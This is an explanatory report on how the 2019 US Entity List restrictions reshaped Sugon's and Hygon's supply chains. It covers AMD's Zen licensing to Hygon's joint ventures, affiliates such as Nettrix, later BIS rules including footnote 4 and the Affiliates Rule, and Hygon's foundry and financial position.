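# How US export restrictions changed the supply chains of Sugon and Hygon

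## The June 2019 Entity List rule: whom it covered and what it left out

Sugon and Hygon are Chinese computing companies that have been under US export restrictions since June 2019. Sugon (中科曙光) builds supercomputers and servers. Hygon (海光信息) designs server processors, and Sugon is its largest shareholder. The restrictions come from the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled goods, software and technology only under licence. When the department added the two companies, both depended heavily on foreign suppliers. Hygon had licensed its processor design from the US chip company AMD and relied on a foreign factory to make the chips, while Sugon sold servers built mainly around Intel processors.

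### The two companies

Sugon grew out of state research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the country's national research organisation, where computer scientists finished their first Dawning supercomputer in 1993 and founded a company three years later to sell such machines. Sugon's shares have traded in Shanghai since 2014. The academy still influences the company through ownership. In a March 2022 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, 海光信息 (2022) identified the CAS Institute of Computing Technology as Sugon's ultimate controller. The institute holds its shares through an asset company, which owned 14.68% of Sugon in May 2025, according to 中科曙光's list of its largest shareholders, *关于筹划本次交易事项停牌前一个交易日前十大股东及前十大流通股股东持股情况的公告* (2025).

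Hygon, founded in October 2014, is a fabless company, which means it designs chips and pays a foundry, or contract chip factory, to make them. Its processors use x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD chips use and that most server software is written for. It also sells accelerators, called DCUs, that do the work of GPUs in AI and scientific computing. It got its first processor design through two joint ventures it formed with AMD in 2016. Hygon was still small when the US government acted. The broker 浙商证券 (2022) gives its revenue as 48 million yuan (about $7 million) in 2018 and 379 million yuan in 2019.

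In May 2025 Sugon and Hygon announced that Hygon would absorb Sugon through a share swap, but they called the deal off that December. On a call with investors, Sugon's president Li Jun blamed the size of the transaction, the number of parties and a changed market (minutes in 中科曙光, *投资者关系活动记录表*, 2025). The two remain separate companies, with Sugon as a shareholder in Hygon.

### What the government decided, and why

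The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export rules, made its decision public on Friday, June 21, 2019. It took effect the following Monday. The text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), and the five additions were:

- Sugon, with nine aliases, most of them variants of "Dawning" and "Shuguang";
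- Hygon, under the spelling "Higon", with its old name THATIC among the aliases;
- Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, the AMD joint venture that designs chips (the Chengdu design company), which confusingly has "Hygon" as an alias;
- Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, or HMC, the other AMD joint venture;
- the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a separate supercomputing institute.

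A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add an organisation, the committee needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

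The committee gave two reasons for listing Sugon. It said the company was one of three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. It also said Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military uses and users of its computers. The other two organisations were the Wuxi institute, whose ownership BIS traced to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army, and the National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the list since 2015.

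BIS made an indirect case against Hygon and the two joint ventures. It described what the three companies did and then relied on their ownership, since Sugon was the "majority owner" of Hygon and Hygon held stakes in both joint ventures. From this the committee concluded that all three posed a significant risk. BIS did not cite any military customer or supercomputer project of Hygon's own.

### Was Sugon the majority owner?

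Sugon became Hygon's largest shareholder in December 2018, when it bought a block of shares from investors owned by the city of Chengdu. It said publicly at the time that it would not seek control, and it did not consolidate Hygon in its accounts. Hygon (海光信息) told the Shanghai exchange that Sugon held between 32.10% and 36.44% of the company from 2019 to 2021. Ordinary shareholder resolutions needed more than half the votes, so Sugon could not pass one alone. Between March 2019 and September 2020, it nominated one of Hygon's eight directors.

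Sugon's stake in Hygon has since fallen to 27.96%, according to coverage of Hygon's third-quarter report for 2026 in *海光信息Q3营收同比增长45.46%，AI驱动高端芯片需求持续攀升* (张, 2026). Most or all of the drop comes from dilution, because Hygon issued new shares when it went public in August 2022. Hygon had warned beforehand that Sugon's stake could fall as low as 25.68%.

Hygon had a motive to play down Sugon's influence. It was applying for a stock market listing, the exchange was questioning it about who controlled the company, and it wanted to sell chips to Inspur, Lenovo and other server makers that compete with Sugon. The percentages are hard to dispute, since Hygon's lawyers and underwriter checked them against registration records, but the claim of independence is less certain. At the end of 2019, 5 of Hygon's 37 managers at department level or above had come from Sugon, rising to 10 of 45 a year later.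 Nie Hua, a former Sugon senior vice president, has controlled another large shareholder, the partnership Tianjin Haifu Tianding, since March 2019, and Li Jun was one of the partnership's core investors. Hygon maintained that these people had left Sugon voluntarily and that the shareholders voted independently.

The mistake made no legal difference, because BIS listed Hygon by name. But it weakens the stated reasoning for listing Hygon, which rested mainly on ownership. The committee could probably have found the same risk if BIS had written "largest shareholder" instead.

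### What changed for a US supplier

BIS set the same terms for all five entities. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including some items made abroad, needs a licence. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. It also withdrew all licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain items without applying.

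The rule applies to "all items" because the licence requirement depends on who the buyer is. Most export controls depend on the product, so an advanced chip needs a licence and an ordinary one does not. In The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf described the effect on anything made in or shipped from the United States: "if it's a toothbrush or server — license required, license denied."

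From June 24, Intel needed a licence, which it was unlikely to get, to ship a US-made server processor to Sugon. The same requirement applied to a distributor re-exporting one from a third country and to a trading company transferring one within China. It also covered software and technical know-how, so it affected AMD's work with the joint ventures. *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions* (O'Keeffe, 2019) named AMD, Intel and Nvidia among the affected suppliers.

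A savings clause let shipments continue on the old terms if they were already aboard a carrier to a port of export on June 24, against actual orders. Goods that had been ordered but were still in a warehouse did not qualify.

The rule still allowed Sugon to use the parts it already had and to sell them to buyers not on the list. Companies could still supply it with foreign-made goods that fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rule did not restrict buying from Sugon or owning its shares. A separate executive order in November 2020 barred Americans from investing in it.

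A stockbroker's note published that weekend, *列入导致短期业务压力，更验证长期稀缺性及安可核心地位* (2019), estimated that Sugon had enough processors in stock for about one quarter. High-performance computers had brought in 80% of its 2018 revenue, and general-purpose servers, which in China ran almost entirely on Intel chips, made up more than four-fifths of that business. The analyst based these estimates on the published accounts, and Sugon did not confirm them.

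### Companies that BIS had not named

The same 2019 rule contains an early example of the list's main weakness, which is that restricted buyers can use unlisted names and addresses. BIS had restricted the National University of Defense Technology in 2015, but found that it kept buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University and from four unlisted addresses. BIS added the alias and the addresses to the list.

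According to DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025), BIS had long applied a "legally distinct" standard, under which a listing covered a company's branch offices but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS named them too. The 2019 rule therefore needed separate entries for Hygon and each joint venture. Any other company affiliated with Sugon could keep buying US exports.

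One such company was Suma, a server manufacturer in Kunshan, near Shanghai. Sugon had owned 30% of Suma since it was founded in December 2017. In its reply to the exchange, Hygon said that Sugon sold the stake in June 2019 and that the decision was Sugon's own. A 2024 Asia Times article puts the sale in July, after the listing, and identifies the buyer as a firm with Nie Hua as its legal representative. The article also calls Suma a unit of the CAS, which seems overstated for 2019. By Hygon's account, two Kunshan companies acting together held 50% of Suma and controlled it, while the academy's holding company had 9.8%.

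Nettrix, a server maker, is the clearer case. Qin Xiaoning, a Sugon vice president who ran its systems products division, founded it in December 2019, six months after the listing. Asia Times reports that about 200 Sugon employees went with her and that the aim was to keep access to US processors. By December 2022 Nettrix had more than a hundred supplier partnerships, including ones with Intel, Nvidia, Broadcom and VMware. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of GPU servers.

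In August 2024 the New York Times reported that all of Nettrix's top executives had come from Sugon and that Nettrix shared a complex in Kunshan with Sugon and other CAS companies. The newspaper also reported that Nettrix had sold servers with Intel and Nvidia chips to Chinese organisations under US sanctions. Nettrix denied helping Sugon get around the restrictions and said its sales broke no rules. Sugon had told investors that February that it did business with Nettrix but held no shares in it. Outsiders cannot check that claim because Nettrix has never published a list of its owners.

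Nettrix's defence has some merit, because BIS had not named the company and the Entity List therefore did not stop Intel and Nvidia from selling to it. Nettrix would have needed a licence to pass the chips on to Sugon or another listed buyer, since the rules also cover transfers inside China. The Wire China notes, however, that Chinese companies can lawfully sell some Nvidia products to listed universities if the products were made outside the United States, fall below certain performance thresholds and contain few enough controlled inputs. A Nettrix server in a listed laboratory therefore does not prove a violation. The case does show that a team of Sugon's former staff could buy openly from the suppliers that Sugon had lost.

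The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route on March 25, 2025. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin Information Industry. BIS accused all four of working on Chinese exascale supercomputers and of providing "significant manufacturing capabilities" to Sugon. The terms were harsher than in 2019, with a policy of denial instead of a presumption of denial and wider coverage of foreign-made items. By then, Nettrix had operated outside the list for more than five years. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary until that January, had called enforcement "an enormously difficult job" and pointed to the bureau's limited resources. Its annual budget was $191 million.

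### The Affiliates Rule

Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to solve the problem with a general rule. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more organisations on the Entity List, without BIS having to name it. Ownership may be direct or indirect, and Reed Smith's *BIS adopts 50% rule to cover affiliates of listed entities* explains that the stakes of several listed owners count together. If the owners face different terms, the strictest apply. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) summarises the rule's purpose as stopping listed companies from diverting goods through affiliates.

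The affiliates rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year on November 10. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026), issued days before that year ended, extends the suspension through January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, a subsidiary that BIS has not named is therefore still outside the list.

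The ownership rule would have changed less for this group of companies than its title suggests. Sugon's stake in Hygon has been below 50% throughout, so Hygon would have escaped the rule without its own entry. HMC would also have escaped, because Hygon holds 49% of it and AMD 51%. The rule would have covered the Chengdu design company, which is 70% owned by Hygon, but Sugon's 30% stake in Suma would not have been enough to bring Suma in. If Sugon is right that it owns no part of Nettrix, the rule would not have reached Nettrix through Sugon either, since former colleagues, a shared site and common customers do not count towards an ownership test.

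Changkuai Computing, a Beijing server company that gives its founding year as 2023 and appears in Nvidia's partner directory, may be the next case. In July 2026 The Wire China found that its website registration number belongs to Hygon. The three inventors on its ten recent patent applications share their names with inventors on patents from both Sugon and Nettrix, and it markets its servers in almost the same words as Nettrix. None of the four companies answered the reporter's questions, and Nvidia said that being in its partner network does not mean a company receives its products. The evidence suggests a close connection but does not show who owns Changkuai, and ownership would decide whether it needs a licence under the Affiliates Rule.

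## The end of AMD's technology transfers to Hygon

AMD and Hygon set up their two joint ventures in February 2016 to produce server processors for the Chinese market. The June 2019 listing cut off the partnership, but AMD had already handed over most of what it had agreed to provide, and it went on earning money from the deal for years.

### The 2016 agreement

AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2019, its annual report to US regulators, describes the financial terms of the ventures. AMD contributed patents in exchange for its shares, and Hygon was responsible for funding the ventures. AMD also licensed processor technology to them for $293 million, payable as they reached agreed milestones, plus a royalty on sales of the resulting chips. In March 2017 the parties added a second agreement covering development work and further intellectual property, with its own royalty.

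HMC, in which AMD holds 51% and Hygon 49%, held the licensed technology and arranged manufacturing. The Chengdu design company, 30% AMD and 70% Hygon, adapted the design and sold the chips. Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, describe how a processor passed between them:

1. AMD licensed a processor core to HMC, with a suggested layout for the rest of the chip.
2. HMC gave the design company a floorplan, which maps where each part of the chip sits.
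3. The design company proposed changes for the Chinese market, and AMD engineers at HMC approved or rejected them.
4. The design company placed an order with HMC, which had a foreign foundry make the chips.
5. HMC sold the finished silicon to the design company, which packaged it in China and sold the processors.

This let AMD keep control of the company that held its technology, while the Chinese side could describe the processor as Chinese. Cutress and Wilson also write that AMD owned at least 51% of Hygon. They seem to have confused Hygon with HMC, since AMD's filing describes Hygon as a third-party Chinese entity.

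It is less clear how much of the design AMD handed over. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019) first reported that the ventures had received the register transfer level code, roughly a processor's source code. AMD denied this to the site the same day, saying that the ventures could modify some parts of the design, but it would not say which technologies it had licensed. This matters for Hygon's later work because engineers can rework a processor far more easily from source code than from a finished layout.

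### Dhyana, the processor that came out of it

The licensed design was the first generation of Zen, the core that AMD introduced in 2017 in its Ryzen desktop and EPYC server processors. Hygon's version, Dhyana, was in production by July 2018. *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs* (Feldman, 2018) cites a description of the chip as essentially an EPYC with a different vendor name and family number stored in it. Linux developers needed fewer than 200 lines of new kernel code to support Dhyana, which fits that description.

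Cutress and Wilson's more detailed test, from February 2020, covered an 8-core Dhyana system and a Sugon server with two 32-core chips. The Hygon chips matched Zen's basic layout and all its cache sizes, but they did some kinds of work more slowly.

| Feature | AMD's first-generation Zen | Dhyana |
|---|---|---|
| Caches (level 2 / level 3) | 512 KB / 8 MB | 512 KB / 8 MB |
| Simple vector additions | 2 per clock cycle | 1 per clock cycle |
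| Vector logic operations | 4 per clock cycle | 2 per clock cycle |
| Hardware support for AES encryption | Yes | No |
| Producing a 32-bit random seed | 1,200 cycles | 1,100 cycles (8-core), 12,000 cycles (32-core) |

Hygon's chip performed about as well as AMD's on whole-number arithmetic. It was slower at floating-point work, which matters more in scientific computing, because it could no longer overlap successive divisions or square roots. In most benchmarks, Hygon's 8-core system performed between AMD's 6-core Ryzen 5 1600X and 8-core 1800X. Its 64-core server did much worse and was often slower than a single 1800X.

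The server result probably understates the finished product's performance. Both systems appear to have been old engineering samples, and Cutress and Wilson could use only half of the server's memory channels. The AVX vector instructions, which speed up heavy numerical work, were switched off, and the testers suspected a firmware bug. The instruction timings are better evidence because they measure the core itself. The testers thought AMD had deliberately slowed the instructions to satisfy US export rules, but AMD would not discuss the changes.

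Hygon's chips used the Chinese encryption standards SM2, SM3 and SM4 where AMD's used Western ones such as AES and RSA. This was the clearest Chinese contribution to Dhyana. But according to notes accompanying the Linux code, the Chinese algorithms also ran successfully on AMD's own EPYC chips, so the change may not have required much new hardware.

People outside China could run these tests only because of the listing. A US subsidiary of Hygon or Sugon that checked chips after manufacture closed because of the restrictions, and its equipment ended up on the market.

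### Did AMD avoid a review?

Six days after the Commerce Department announced the listing, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into the deal, *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019). It drew on company and government filings and on interviews with more than a dozen people, including current and former officials, chip executives and lawyers.

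By their account, Pentagon officials became alarmed shortly before AMD announced the deal, when they learned of a promise, made in a presentation in China, that the deal would make the country a leader in processors. They pressed AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks. AMD refused, arguing that the committee had no authority over this kind of venture. The Treasury, which leads the committee, eventually agreed with AMD.

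In June 2017 the Commerce Department sent AMD a letter saying it suspected the deal broke export controls, and AMD replied that it was following the rules. In Congress, a proposal to let CFIUS review more joint ventures abroad failed after companies objected. The Pentagon itself then took the rare step of submitting the deal to CFIUS, and the case was still unresolved when Commerce put the ventures on the Entity List.

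The officials objected mainly to the two-company structure. CFIUS reviews foreign control of US businesses, and AMD controlled HMC. AMD had also removed the parts of the chip that would have needed an export licence, such as its encryption technology. Robert Spalding, a retired general who had worked on the issue at the White House, said AMD was "using the letter of the law to violate the spirit of the law."

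AMD responded the same day. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* prints the company's statement in full. AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies from 2015 onwards, and that none had objected to the ventures or the transfer. It said Commerce had told it beforehand that the technology was not restricted. AMD also said that the technology performed worse than other processors already on the market, and that the company had taken steps to protect it from reverse engineering. AMD told the Journal that it had chosen the structure for business and technical reasons and to comply with regulations. The Journal stood by its reporting, according to Fortune.

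AMD's account and the Journal's conflict less than they seem to. AMD says nobody objected before it formed the ventures and transferred the technology. Most of the objections the Journal reported came later, and the Commerce letter came 16 months after the deal. The accounts do conflict over the weeks before the announcement, when the Pentagon was already worried, and neither side has published the correspondence that would settle the question. AMD has the stronger legal case. The Treasury accepted its argument about CFIUS, and even the Journal reported that AMD needed no export licence for the stripped-down design. The officials were mostly complaining about a gap in the rules.

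The 2020 test partly supports both AMD's and the Journal's accounts of Dhyana's performance. Dhyana was slower than AMD's own chips at several tasks, consistent with AMD's statement, but its core was recognisably the one in AMD's current server processors when production began. The Journal also treated Sugon as AMD's partner, but AMD's contracts were with Hygon and the ventures, and Sugon was not yet Hygon's largest shareholder when AMD signed them.

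### How much did the listing itself end?

On June 4, 2019, more than two weeks before the listing, Tom's Hardware published an interview with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. She called the deal "a single-generation technology license" and said AMD was not discussing any further transfers. Hygon would therefore not get Zen 2, the next version of the core, which AMD was about to start selling. She added that the ventures were now doing most of the work and AMD had little left to do.

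AMD's accounts indicate that it had largely finished transferring the design by the end of 2018. During that year, it completed all the technology milestones in the 2017 development agreement and recorded $86 million in revenue for them. A milestone under the original 2016 licence was still outstanding.

So the listing was probably not the direct reason Hygon did not get a Zen 2 licence, but it created a legal barrier to AMD reversing its business decision. US pressure may also have influenced that decision. Su did not say whether the trade war had played a part, but AMD had by then spent about three years arguing with the Pentagon. Sugon seems to have expected more technology from AMD, since Tom's Hardware reported that Sugon had planned an exascale computer based on Zen 2.

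AMD said it had restricted trade in products with the listed companies and taken steps to prevent any technology transfer. Hygon immediately lost the help of the engineers who knew the design best. AMD now needed a government licence to send technology even to HMC, which it majority-owned. The rule also threatened HMC's orders with its foreign foundry, a more urgent problem than the loss of future designs.

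Hygon kept the design it already had. The ventures could go on using and modifying it without AMD's help, and AMD remained a shareholder. AMD's later accounts show that the project survived the restrictions, although Cutress and Wilson concluded in early 2020 that the restrictions had in effect ended it.

### What AMD earned before and after

AMD reports income from the 2016 licence as "licensing gain". The table combines figures from AMD's annual and quarterly reports with a figure for 2016 from Tom's Hardware.

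| Year | Amount recorded | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $88 million | 2016 licence |
| 2017 | $52 million | 2016 licence |
| 2018 | $86 million | 2017 development agreement |
| 2019 | $60 million | 2016 licence, all recorded by March |
| 2020 | None in the first half | |
| 2021 | $12 million | Licensing gain, including royalties |
| 2022 | $102 million | A licence milestone and royalties |
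| 2023 | $34 million | Royalties |
| 2024 | $48 million | Licensing gain, without a breakdown |

Before the listing, AMD had recorded about $200 million of the $293 million in licence fees. The income then stopped, and AMD reported no licensing gain in the first half of 2020. Licensing income resumed in 2021. In the first quarter of 2022, almost three years after the listing, AMD recorded $83 million from a milestone and royalties, which probably included most of the fees still outstanding.

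AMD has not said what that milestone was. It may not have involved a new transfer, because a milestone can depend on the customer's own progress, such as getting a product to market. The Entity List restricts what a US company sends to a listed buyer, whereas a royalty is a payment from the buyer to the US company. AMD states in each of these reports that it is complying with the listing.

AMD's notes on the ventures show no write-down. AMD valued the ventures at zero in its accounts at the end of 2019, and its *Form 10-K* (2023) still lists them at zero. AMD had contributed patents and did not have to cover the ventures' losses, so it had little capital to lose.

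The deal was also small for AMD by 2019. On the day of the listing, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. adds AMD partner and other Chinese tech companies to export blacklist* called it a high-margin business that was "not material". That is fair for revenue, since AMD recorded $60 million from the deal in 2019, against sales of $6.7 billion. It is less fair for profit, because licence income costs little to earn and AMD's net income that year was only $341 million.

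AMD changed how it presents licensing gain in 2025, so the item's disappearance from its main income statement does not show that the royalties ended. When AMD restated its figures for the first quarter of 2024, marketing and administrative costs fell from $620 million to $607 million. The $13 million difference equals the amount AMD had previously shown as licensing gain. AMD still names the item in its accounts for 2025.

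### The Zen design in Hygon's later processors

Without AMD's help, Hygon had to rely mainly on its own engineering for any later improvements. The royalties are the best evidence that it kept building on Zen, or at least kept selling Zen-based chips, because AMD earns them only on products developed from the technology it licensed in 2016. According to AMD, royalties came to $4 million in the first quarter of 2021, and its licensing gain was $10 million in the first quarter of 2023 and $13 million in the first quarter of 2024. Sales of chips that earn AMD a royalty therefore seem to have been growing well after the listing. AMD does not publish the royalty rate, so the number of processors sold cannot be calculated from the payments.

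A later benchmark result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *China's dual 16-core Hygon CPU server rack barely outperforms a quad-core Skylake* describes a server with two 16-core Hygon processors running at 3 GHz. In Geekbench AI, a test of machine-learning tasks, its 32 cores only just beat a four-core Intel laptop chip from the 2015 Skylake generation. The article attributes the poor score to Hygon's continued use of first-generation Zen.

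The design's age may not fully explain the low score. Machine-learning tests rely heavily on vector instructions, and Dhyana's were switched off when Cutress and Wilson tested it. A similar fault, or software that did not recognise the chip, could produce a very low score on a better processor. The identification code in the result, 900F22, places the chip in family 18 (in hexadecimal), one above the number AMD used for Zen, but Hygon has used its own family number since Dhyana. Neither the code nor the royalties show how much of the core Hygon has redesigned since 2019. Determining that would require instruction-level measurements of the newer chips, like those Cutress and Wilson made of Dhyana.

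## Who makes Hygon's chips: foreign foundries and their replacements

Hygon could keep designing processors without AMD's engineers, but it still needed a foundry to make them. It does not disclose which one it uses now. The public evidence consists of the US rules on foreign-made chips, the risk warnings in Hygon's filings, and its financial accounts, which show how much it buys and how far in advance it pays.

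### When US rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

A foreign foundry needs a licence to supply Hygon only if its chips are subject to the EAR. A chip made outside the United States is subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, generally 25% for goods going to China, or if it falls under a foreign direct product rule. EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* explains that such rules cover goods made abroad that are the "direct product" of certain US software or technology.

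A finished processor contains few US parts, but hardly any advanced foundry can make one without US equipment and design software. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore be well under the threshold for US content and still need a licence under a direct product rule.

In June 2019 BIS had no direct product rule aimed at Hygon (海光信息). An older rule of this kind covered only goods that were themselves controlled for national security reasons, which ordinary server processors generally were not, so a Taiwanese foundry could probably have kept supplying Hygon lawfully. In its March 2022 reply to the Shanghai exchange, Hygon similarly said that the listing limited dealings in items with a high proportion of restricted US technology.

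That changed on October 21, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) widened the direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including all five added in June 2019. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) explains that the rule identifies them by a new "footnote 4" in their entries. FEOC Platform's *Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit* page reproduces the Chengdu design company's entry with the footnote.

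A foreign-made chip now needs a licence if it meets two conditions:

- specified US technology or software went into making it, or the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of such technology;
- the supplier knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the sale, or that the chip will go into something such a company makes or orders.

The test has no performance threshold, so it covers old server processors as well as new AI accelerators. EMSNow compares it to footnote 1, the earlier version for Huawei. Hygon had described its Entity List status to the stock exchange, but that description was out of date about two months after the company went public.

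Footnote 4 also legally covers factories in China, because the licence requirement applies to transfers within the country and Chinese foundries use US equipment too, but BIS has much less power to enforce it there. The October 2022 package also restricted supplies to Chinese plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres (nm) or below. These figures are labels for generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The package thus closed most foreign factories to Hygon and made it harder for Chinese ones to expand. The limits on Chinese plants are unrelated to Hygon's listing and affect every chip designer in the country.

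### Who made the first chips?

GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry, probably made Dhyana, though reports at the time did not settle the question. In *AMD THATIC Hit With U.S. Blacklist, No More Zen Cores For China*, published the day BIS announced the listing, Williams says the manufacturer was either GlobalFoundries or Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry.

The technical evidence favours GlobalFoundries as the manufacturer, since it made AMD's own first-generation Zen chips on a 14 nm process. Dhyana kept the Zen core's basic layout, and moving a design to another company's process takes a lot of work. Hygon also lists the 7285, a second-generation server chip, as a 14 nm chip, whereas TSMC called its comparable process 16 nm.

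If this is right, US export controls covered the first chips even without a direct product rule. GlobalFoundries ran its 14 nm process in Malta, New York, so shipments from there were ordinary US exports and needed a licence as soon as the listing took effect.

Yet Hygon's sales kept growing, according to the revenue figures in its 2022 reply:

| Revenue, million yuan | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
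| First-generation processors | 379 | 510 | 292 |
| Second-generation processors | 0 | 512 | 1,780 |
| DCU accelerators | 0 | 0 | 239 |

Hygon could have met much of the demand for its first-generation chips from stock, but this is less likely for the second generation. Hygon sent the first second-generation samples to a customer in June 2019, the month of the listing, and sold the first chips in April 2020, so a foundry almost certainly made most of them after the listing. Hygon also describes a project to tune the manufacturing process for both generations, which ran until September 2019, but does not say whose process it was.

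GlobalFoundries may have obtained a licence, or Hygon may have switched foundries. Samsung would have been a convenient choice, since GlobalFoundries had licensed its 14 nm process from Samsung, but Hygon has not confirmed a switch.

The evidence that Hygon lost TSMC as a supplier is even weaker. Williams mentions TSMC only as one of two possible manufacturers, and neither Hygon's 2022 reply nor its latest annual report names it. If TSMC was making any Hygon chip in October 2022, such as the DCU that had gone on sale the year before, footnote 4 would have required TSMC to stop or get a licence. But the rule does not show that Hygon was ever a TSMC customer.

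### The Phytium comparison

TSMC's break with Phytium, another Chinese processor designer, is better documented. The Commerce Department put Phytium on the Entity List on April 8, 2021, after the Washington Post had linked its chips to hypersonic missile research. The South China Morning Post reported on April 14 that TSMC would take no new orders from the company, according to Cho's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium*. Phytium would have to rely on its stock of 7 nm chips. Shares in Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that had helped design the chips, fell by a quarter.

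Phytium did not have footnote 4 at that point either. BIS added it in October 2022, when it included the seven organisations from the April 2021 listing among the 28. TSMC therefore seems to have stopped taking Phytium's orders 18 months before a direct product rule clearly required it to. TSMC said only that it follows export rules. It may have found another reason the chips needed a licence, or decided that Phytium was not worth the risk.

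A foundry could have dropped Hygon in 2019 for the same reasons. But Hygon's sales in 2020 and 2021 suggest that at least one foundry kept making its chips or that another quickly took over. A Chinese foundry might not have taken Hygon's orders at the time. Cho notes that SMIC, China's leading foundry, was avoiding listed customers such as Huawei for fear of further US sanctions.

### Design software and ready-made circuits

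Hygon also depended on foreign suppliers at the design stage. Chip designers lay out and check their circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they use under licences that expire. In March 2022 Hygon (海光信息) disclosed that it had not yet renewed its contracts with some EDA suppliers. If the existing licences ran out, it would have to pay to switch to other suppliers.

Hygon did not name these suppliers. Cho lists the US companies Cadence and Synopsys as suppliers to Phytium, and they are also the most likely suppliers to Hygon. Losing their design software would not stop a foundry from making chips Hygon has already designed, but it would slow Hygon's work on the next design.

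Hygon was further ahead in replacing IP cores, the ready-made circuit blocks that chip designers buy from specialists. It had bought foreign blocks for its earlier processors to connect them to memory, expansion cards and USB devices. It could use these blocks for as long as it sold those processors, but each new generation needed new ones. Hygon told the exchange that it had replaced the foreign blocks for its next generation by buying from Chinese firms, commissioning work or designing its own. It named three Chinese companies with similar products on the market, including Wuhan-based Innosilicon (武汉芯动科技).

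Blocks of this kind are usually tied to one manufacturing process, so Hygon would have needed new ones to move to another foundry. The replacements are consistent with a move to a Chinese foundry, but the loss of Hygon's foreign IP suppliers alone could also explain them.

### Hygon's present foundry

Hygon's supplier lists do not identify a foundry. The 2022 reply lists suppliers to HMC, which served as Hygon's production centre, as "Company 1", "Company 8" and "Company 13". Hygon's annual report for 2025 (海光信息, 2026) ranks suppliers without naming them. The five largest received 53% of Hygon's purchasing budget, and the biggest received 1.46 billion yuan, or 17%. Two of the five are related companies.

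The report still warns that geopolitics or the Entity List could lead foundries, packaging firms, IP suppliers and EDA companies to stop working with Hygon, and that some of them would be costly to replace.

Hygon says it has put together a complete domestic supply chain for packaging, the stage at which a contractor mounts the finished silicon and adds its external connections. It is less specific about the silicon itself, saying in the same account of its technology only that its design methods support the industry's mainstream processes.

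A Chinese foundry is still the most likely manufacturer. Hygon's revenue reached 14.38 billion yuan in 2025, more than six times the 2021 figure, so it cannot have relied on chips bought before October 2022. A foreign foundry that uses US equipment would need a licence, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. SMIC is the obvious candidate because few other Chinese foundries can make such advanced processors, but this is a conclusion by elimination. Hygon has also not said which manufacturing process its newest chips use.

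### Secure supply or stockpiling?

Hygon's revenue rose 57.58% to 14.95 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to its third-quarter report, 海光信息 (2026). Over the same period, its operations used 2.44 billion yuan more cash than they brought in, compared with a surplus of 2.26 billion yuan a year earlier.

| Billion yuan | End of 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
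| Prepayments to suppliers | 2.885 | 5.885 |
| Inventories | 6.406 | 8.921 |
| Unpaid customer bills | 4.034 | 6.026 |
| Customers' advance payments | 2.019 | 0.012 |
| Short- and long-term loans | 3.950 | 6.116 |

Hygon attributes the cash outflow to building up stock so that it can guarantee deliveries and take advantage of demand, but changes in customer payments also contributed. Inventories and prepayments together grew by 5.5 billion yuan, while customers owed 2 billion more and had paid 2 billion less in advance. Customers were helping to pay for Hygon's stock at the end of 2025, but by September Hygon was financing almost all of it itself, partly with loans.

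Hygon was holding a large reserve of inventory, but it had grown roughly in line with the business. 张 puts Hygon's cost of sales for the nine months at 6.49 billion yuan. At that rate, the September inventories would last a little over twelve months, about the same as at the end of 2025.

Prepayments, the better sign of stockpiling, rose from less than six months' cost of sales to about eight. They had also more than doubled during 2025, which Hygon attributed in its annual report to longer purchasing times and additional "strategic" stocking. Customers usually pay this far ahead when suppliers can choose whom to serve. The payments reserve supply, but the goods have not yet been delivered.

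Higher prices also account for some of the increase. Hygon reported that memory and other materials became more expensive in 2025, and that packaging and testing contractors raised their fees because capacity was tight. Its spending on direct materials rose 126% that year, more than twice as fast as revenue.

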